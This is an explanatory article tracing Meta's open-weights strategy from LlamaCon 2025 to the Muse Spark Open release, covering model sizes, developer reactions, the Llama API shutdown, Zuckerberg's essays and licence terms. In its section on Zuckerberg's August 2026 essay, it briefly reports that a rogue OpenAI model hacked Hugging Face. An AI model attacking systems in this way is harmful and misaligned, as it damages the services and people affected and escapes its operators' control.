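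Some commenters on the programmer forum Hacker News guessed, without offering evidence, that Meta had a reasoning model ready and held it back when Qwen3 appeared. Nvidia had already partly met the need for a Llama reasoning model with Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra, which is built on Meta's weights. The attendee who wrote for AEI said it outperformed R1 at half its size. The model was a good advertisement for open weights, although it relied on an older Llama.

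### Too big to run at home

Qwen3 also came in the sizes that many Llama users wanted. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, Scout's 109 billion parameters need about 55 gigabytes, not counting working memory. That fits on one H100, but the best gaming cards of the time had only 24 or 32 gigabytes. At the same precision, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs about 4 gigabytes, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 about 16.

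Willison (2025), in *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, thought the reaction to Llama 4 had been muted partly because so few people had hardware that could run it. By contrast, he expected the two smallest Qwen3 models to run on an iPhone and the 32-billion-parameter model to run on his 64-gigabyte Mac with plenty of memory to spare.

The obstacle was Llama 4's total size rather than its mixture-of-experts design. One of the Qwen3 models used the same design with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and a Hacker News user found it "still very usable" without a graphics card, on a processor two generations old. Lambert asked why Meta was designing models like a company that sells access to them when its audience downloads them. A large mixture of experts saves computing time, the main expense for a company answering millions of requests, but hobbyists and university researchers usually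 run out of memory first. Zuckerberg told Nadella that Meta had built Llama 4 to run well on H100s because Meta used them itself.

The loudest complaints came from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Llama for people who run models on their own machines. One member, Dr_Karminski, wrote in early April that he was "incredibly disappointed" after Llama 4 did worse than DeepSeek's V3 on tasks such as simulating balls bouncing inside a heptagon.

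Meta knew about the demand. Zuckerberg also mentioned "Little Llama", the planned small Llama 4, in his conversation with Ghodsi, but gave no date. Dom Divakaruni, a director of product at Meta, said in a later session that a successor to the small Llama 3 would come "soon". By the end of the day, Engadget's reporters had heard "so many Little Llama teases" but no firm news.

### Reactions on the day

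The online audience was modest. A few minutes before the start, Engadget saw 867 people watching on YouTube, where large technology events usually draw thousands by that point. Winkler reported that 30,000 people watched the keynote, but that the audience soon fell below 10,000 for Zuckerberg's conversation with Ghodsi, which came next. The drop surprised him, given Zuckerberg's fame.

In the Hacker News thread about Meta's blog post *Everything we announced at our first LlamaCon*, the user hedayet praised Meta for making the market more competitive and liked the new protection tools, but found the list of announcements "super shallow". He wrote that closed models had long had APIs like Meta's and that the section on fast inference contained no speed figures. Winkler found the API useful but not new, and thought Meta had gone from leading the market in open models to being one of many followers.

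Forum posts are not a representative sample of developers, since people with a complaint are more likely to post. Some of the same commenters also offered praise. One who had to sort thousands of documents on a single gaming graphics card found that Llama 3.3 did it far better than newer models from Microsoft, Google and Mistral. Willison credited Meta with having several hosting companies ready to serve Llama 4 on its first day, which Alibaba had not arranged for Qwen3.

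Business customers had different reasons to be pleased. Ghodsi said Llama helped Databricks keep prices down, and described how Crisis Text Line, a counselling service, used a customised version to identify people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Databricks sells tools for building on models like Llama, so he had a commercial interest in promoting it, but Crisis Text Line's work is a serious use of an adapted model.

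The AEI attendee, whom Meta had invited, was the most enthusiastic. He considered open models a strategic asset in the United States' competition with China, and said he would much rather see countries in the Global South build on American open models than on Chinese ones. He also praised Meta for inviting people from public policy and civil society.

He and the disappointed developers were judging different things. A developer needs a model for a particular job and can compare Llama with everything else available that week, so a better model released the night before matters a lot. A policy analyst cares more about whose technology other countries will depend on in ten years, which one dull keynote hardly affects. But the strategic benefit depends on developers choosing Llama, and they had just been offered strong Chinese models in more convenient sizes under a freer licence. Lambert shared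 the attendee's wish for an American standard and was sad to conclude that Llama was no longer one.

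## Did Meta keep to its open-weights strategy after the keynote?

At LlamaCon, Cox promised "dot" releases of Llama 4, Zuckerberg and Divakaruni talked about a small Llama 4 model, and Behemoth was still a preview. Meta released none of them in the following year. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model. It was Meta's first AI model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In August 2026, Meta's developer site still listed only Llama 3 and Llama 4 under the Llama name, next to the newer Muse models. Meta did eventually release a new model for a single gaming card, but it belonged to the Muse family and came more than fifteen months after the keynote.

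### A new laboratory and a more cautious letter

In mid-2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs to build its most advanced models. (Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people.) Batycka reported in *Why Meta's Muse Spark ditched open-source AI* that Alexandr Wang's team there built Muse Spark from scratch after Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, the company Wang used to run.

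Zuckerberg set out his aims for this work in a public letter, "Personal Superintelligence", in July 2025. He wrote that the world should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". TechCrunch's article *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* treated the wording as significant, because Meta had used its open models to set itself apart from OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

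He had sounded much surer a year earlier, when he wrote in a 2024 blog post that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can think the world needs open models without thinking that every model should be open. But in 2024 he also expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year, while the letter allowed for a future in which Meta's open models weren't the industry's best.

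Zuckerberg's safety reason is a serious one, because nobody can recall published weights. It would have been more convincing if he had given a test for deciding which models were too dangerous to publish. Without one, developers couldn't predict which models Meta would hold back, or tell whether it was doing so for safety or commercial reasons.

### Muse Spark comes out closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the launch as a clean break from Llama, whose reception had been middling. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would also include "new open source models".

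Muse Spark was a reasoning model, the kind Ghodsi had nudged Zuckerberg for on stage a year earlier. It could also accept images, use other software as tools and coordinate several AI agents. It led on some tests of health knowledge and multimodal skills but fell short in coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. It filled the biggest gap in Meta's range, but Llama developers couldn't download it.

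At first, developers couldn't easily build on Muse Spark either. They responded to the April launch by asking for a way to use the model in their software, according to Meta's developer guide, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026). An API would meet that request but wouldn't resolve Zuckerberg's own objections to closed models, which now applied to Meta.

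### The Llama API closes

Meta shut down the Llama API on 6 July 2026, after fourteen months in preview. Every request then returned a notice that the service had closed, with directions to alternatives, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The Llama models remained available to download, and Meta advised customers to move to other companies that hosted them.

Within days, on 8 July, Meta published its guide to the replacement, the Meta Model API. On 9 July, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced an improved model for the API, and rewritten terms of service took effect. ConductAtlas noted that the terms covered "Meta Models" in general rather than just Llama. They no longer excluded the EU from multimodal models, but the preview was open only to developers in the United States.

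Meta set prices for the new API, which it had not done for the old one. Muse Spark 1.1 cost started at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, more than five times what hosting companies had typically charged for Maverick in April 2025. Meta bills the model's reasoning as output. If a customer sends a 1,000-token question and the model reasons for 4,000 tokens before writing a 500-token answer, the request costs about 2 cents, compared with about a third of a cent without the reasoning. Customers can choose how much reasoning the model does, so they can save money on simple jobs by keeping it low.

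*Meta bets on price to crack AI model market* (Hsiao, 2026) described the decision to charge as a bet on where the economics of AI were heading. Investors were already asking whether the industry had built more computing power than it could use profitably. Zuckerberg's earlier argument that Meta's GPUs earned more from advertising than from hosting depends on GPUs being scarce, so it weakens if Meta has some to spare.

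The new API accepts requests in Anthropic's format as well as OpenAI's, so connecting to it is as easy as before. But the guide describes no way to download Muse Spark 1.1 or to fine-tune it. The Llama API had let customers take their model with them if they left, which customers of the new service could not do. Paluri had called this kind of "API for intelligence" ridiculous in 2024. For the next fourteen weeks, it was the only kind of access Meta sold to its best models.

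### Did open weights prevent lock-in?

The shutdown was a fair test of the keynote's main selling point for open weights, which mostly held up. Firms that had built on Scout or downloaded a tuned model could continue elsewhere, but any that had left a tuned model on Meta's servers presumably had to download it before the service closed.

It is unclear whether Meta published the original weights of Llama 3.3 8B, the small model it offered for tuning. Customers who had tuned the model could keep their versions, but those who had only called the standard model through the API may have had to switch to an older 8-billion-parameter Llama and test their product again, an inconvenience that open weights are supposed to prevent.

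Other hosts also retire models. The data company Snowflake scheduled Scout and several Llama 3 models for removal on 10 July, four days after Meta's shutdown, according to *Cortex model deprecations for June 2026* (2026). The cloud company DigitalOcean was still recommending Maverick in August, as a replacement for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which it dropped (*Release Note*, 2026). A Snowflake customer who liked Scout could look for another host or run it on a rented server, options that customers don't have when a closed model disappears. But fewer hosts offer a model as it ages, so the customer may eventually have to do all the work of running it.

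Open weights also did not guarantee a successor. Developers who had chosen Llama kept the models they had in April 2025, but Llama fell behind as competitors' models improved a great deal over the next sixteen months.

### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words in favour of spreading AI widely. He promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that the new laboratory was running. The word "resume" implies that Meta had stopped, and "some" repeats the caution of the 2025 letter.

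His main argument was about power. People disagree about what is good, so he didn't think any single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. He compared AI to a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He concluded that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

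This is a good argument for letting everyone use AI, but it doesn't show that Meta should publish weights. A free assistant on Meta's servers would also give everyone a superintelligent lawyer. Open weights matter if people need protection from the company that supplies the lawyer, which could withdraw it or change how it behaves. Zuckerberg did promise a private mode in which Meta couldn't see users' information, but people using it would still depend on Meta to keep the service running.

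He argued more specifically that widely used open systems become safer because more people find their flaws, fix them and upgrade. A recent incident supported part of this argument. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that a rogue OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, which then defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Defenders can therefore need a model that won't refuse them. The comparison with upgrading software is weaker. An old, flawed copy of a program mainly endangers whoever runs it, whereas an old model with weak safeguards is useful to an attacker, who has no reason to upgrade.

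On biological weapons, Zuckerberg admitted there was little history to go on. He preferred controlling dangerous materials because he thought it would be easier than controlling knowledge, and he said companies should change course if harmful cases appeared. A company cannot do that with weights it has already published, though it could with a model on its own servers.

He also wanted the United States to lead in open models. He opposed banning foreign ones and asked instead for lighter restrictions on American companies' training data. He took a side in the dispute over distillation, defending it on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) explained that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models.

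Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. Their review could stop a dangerous release, although Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta was founder-controlled. The arrangement doesn't require Meta to release anything.

Reactions to Zuckerberg's essay varied. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agreed with his case for openness but considered him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it, and noted that 404 Media had called the essay "deranged". Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested commercial motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness gave the company a way to stand out and a political argument for government support.

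### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

On the same day as the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger, closed Muse Spark. Reuters reported that it was designed for agentic tasks and could run on a Mac or on a PC with one graphics card. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. It is the closest thing Meta released to "Little Llama", though it is nearly four times the size of the popular 8-billion-parameter Llama.

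Muse Glimmer's licence was also much freer than Llama's. The model was released under Apache 2.0, according to its model card, which arpecious (2026) reproduced in *Optime 30B*, a model derived from Muse Glimmer. Developers had liked the same licence on Qwen3.

Zuckerberg also promised that in the coming weeks Meta would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta did so nine weeks later, on 15 October, and announced the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token, and it accepts up to a million tokens of context. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirmed that the weights were for version 1.2.

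Meta advertised that Muse Spark Open could run at home on two Apple Mac Studios. Each can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the model at 8 bits per parameter, which takes 816 gigabytes, but not at 16 bits, which takes twice that. Few people own even one Mac Studio with that much memory. The model is twice the size of Maverick, which hobbyists already found too big, and most developers will use it through one of the seven hosting services Meta listed.

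Before the release, Meta gave the model extra safety training so that it would resist misuse even without filters. Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, because it was weaker than Muse Spark 1.3, which came out earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it was Muse Spark 1.2 with safer behaviour and a score one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index. That would be a small loss if the safeguards last, but Meta's announcement didn't include any measurement of how well they survive further training by users. Meta said the model met its thresholds for release and that a full evaluation report would follow "soon". It would have been better to publish the full report first, since the release couldn't be reversed.

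| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | closed | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | closed | – |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | October | closed | – |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | open | Muse Model License |

### What the Muse licence allows

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open and said its commercial terms would let "many developers" use the model for free. Lambert reviewed the licence's restrictions.

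A company that uses the model in a product must display the words "Built with Muse". Meta had a similar rule for Llama, and Lambert observed that almost nobody obeys such rules.

The revenue limit matters much more. A company that deploys the model needs a separate licence from Meta if its whole business takes in more than $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, even if none of that money comes from the model. This limit reaches far more companies than Llama 4's threshold of 700 million monthly users, which affected only a few very large ones. Spotify, the customer featured at LlamaCon, is among the companies over the new limit. The licence does allow internal research and internal applications. Lambert explained that other makers of open models have adopted similar limits to get a share of the revenue when hosting companies resell access.

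As with Llama, users must also follow an acceptable-use policy. These conditions cover derivatives and the model's outputs. A developer who uses Muse Spark Open to write training examples for another model can't be sure what obligations come with those examples. These terms are hard to reconcile with the defence of distillation that Zuckerberg published two months earlier.

Lambert expected many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. His prediction may hold for startups, but a large company's lawyers will not want to rely on it. Lambert considered the terms an unnecessary risk for Meta as it tried to win developers back.

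### How it compared with Chinese models

Meta's claim to have the most capable open-weight model was limited to the United States. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open above GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It was behind Zhipu's GLM 5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released in July. He estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, had together roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than anything from the West.

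A model in second place may still attract users. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models are adopted far more widely than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models are usually released first. He judged Muse Spark Open good enough to benefit from the growing demand for AI that companies can run themselves.

### A broken commitment or a selective one?

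A few days before Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. On standard benchmarks, Lambert ranked it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. Security is consistent with the 2025 letter, but performance is harder to understand as a reason, because publishing a model's weights doesn't make it work any worse.

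Developers who feel that Meta broke its word have a good case. Cox told them that open source was here to stay, but within a year Meta's new flagship model was closed. Meta never released the Llama 4 updates or the small Llama 4, and it shut down the Llama API while it was still in preview. The licence for the most capable open model Meta now offers requires many established companies to ask permission before using the model in their products.

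Meta's defenders can answer that it never promised to publish everything. Zuckerberg had said before the keynote that Meta built Llama for its own use and decided afterwards whether to release it. In his letter, he gave developers more than eight months' warning before Muse Spark. When he launched that model, he promised open models in the same family. Meta had released two by mid-October, one under a freer licence than Llama 4's.

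Selective opening fairly describes what Meta has done since August 2026, but not the previous sixteen months, when it released no open-weight successor to Llama 4. Meta broke its specific promises about Llama, though it later resumed the broader strategy in a narrower form. In April 2025 developers could download the best models Meta had released. By October 2026 they could download Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta had already moved on to Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. An earlier model is adequate for many products, and the Apache licence on Muse Glimmer is irrevocable, so a firm can build on that model without worrying that Meta will take it back, though it can't count on Meta to publish the next one.
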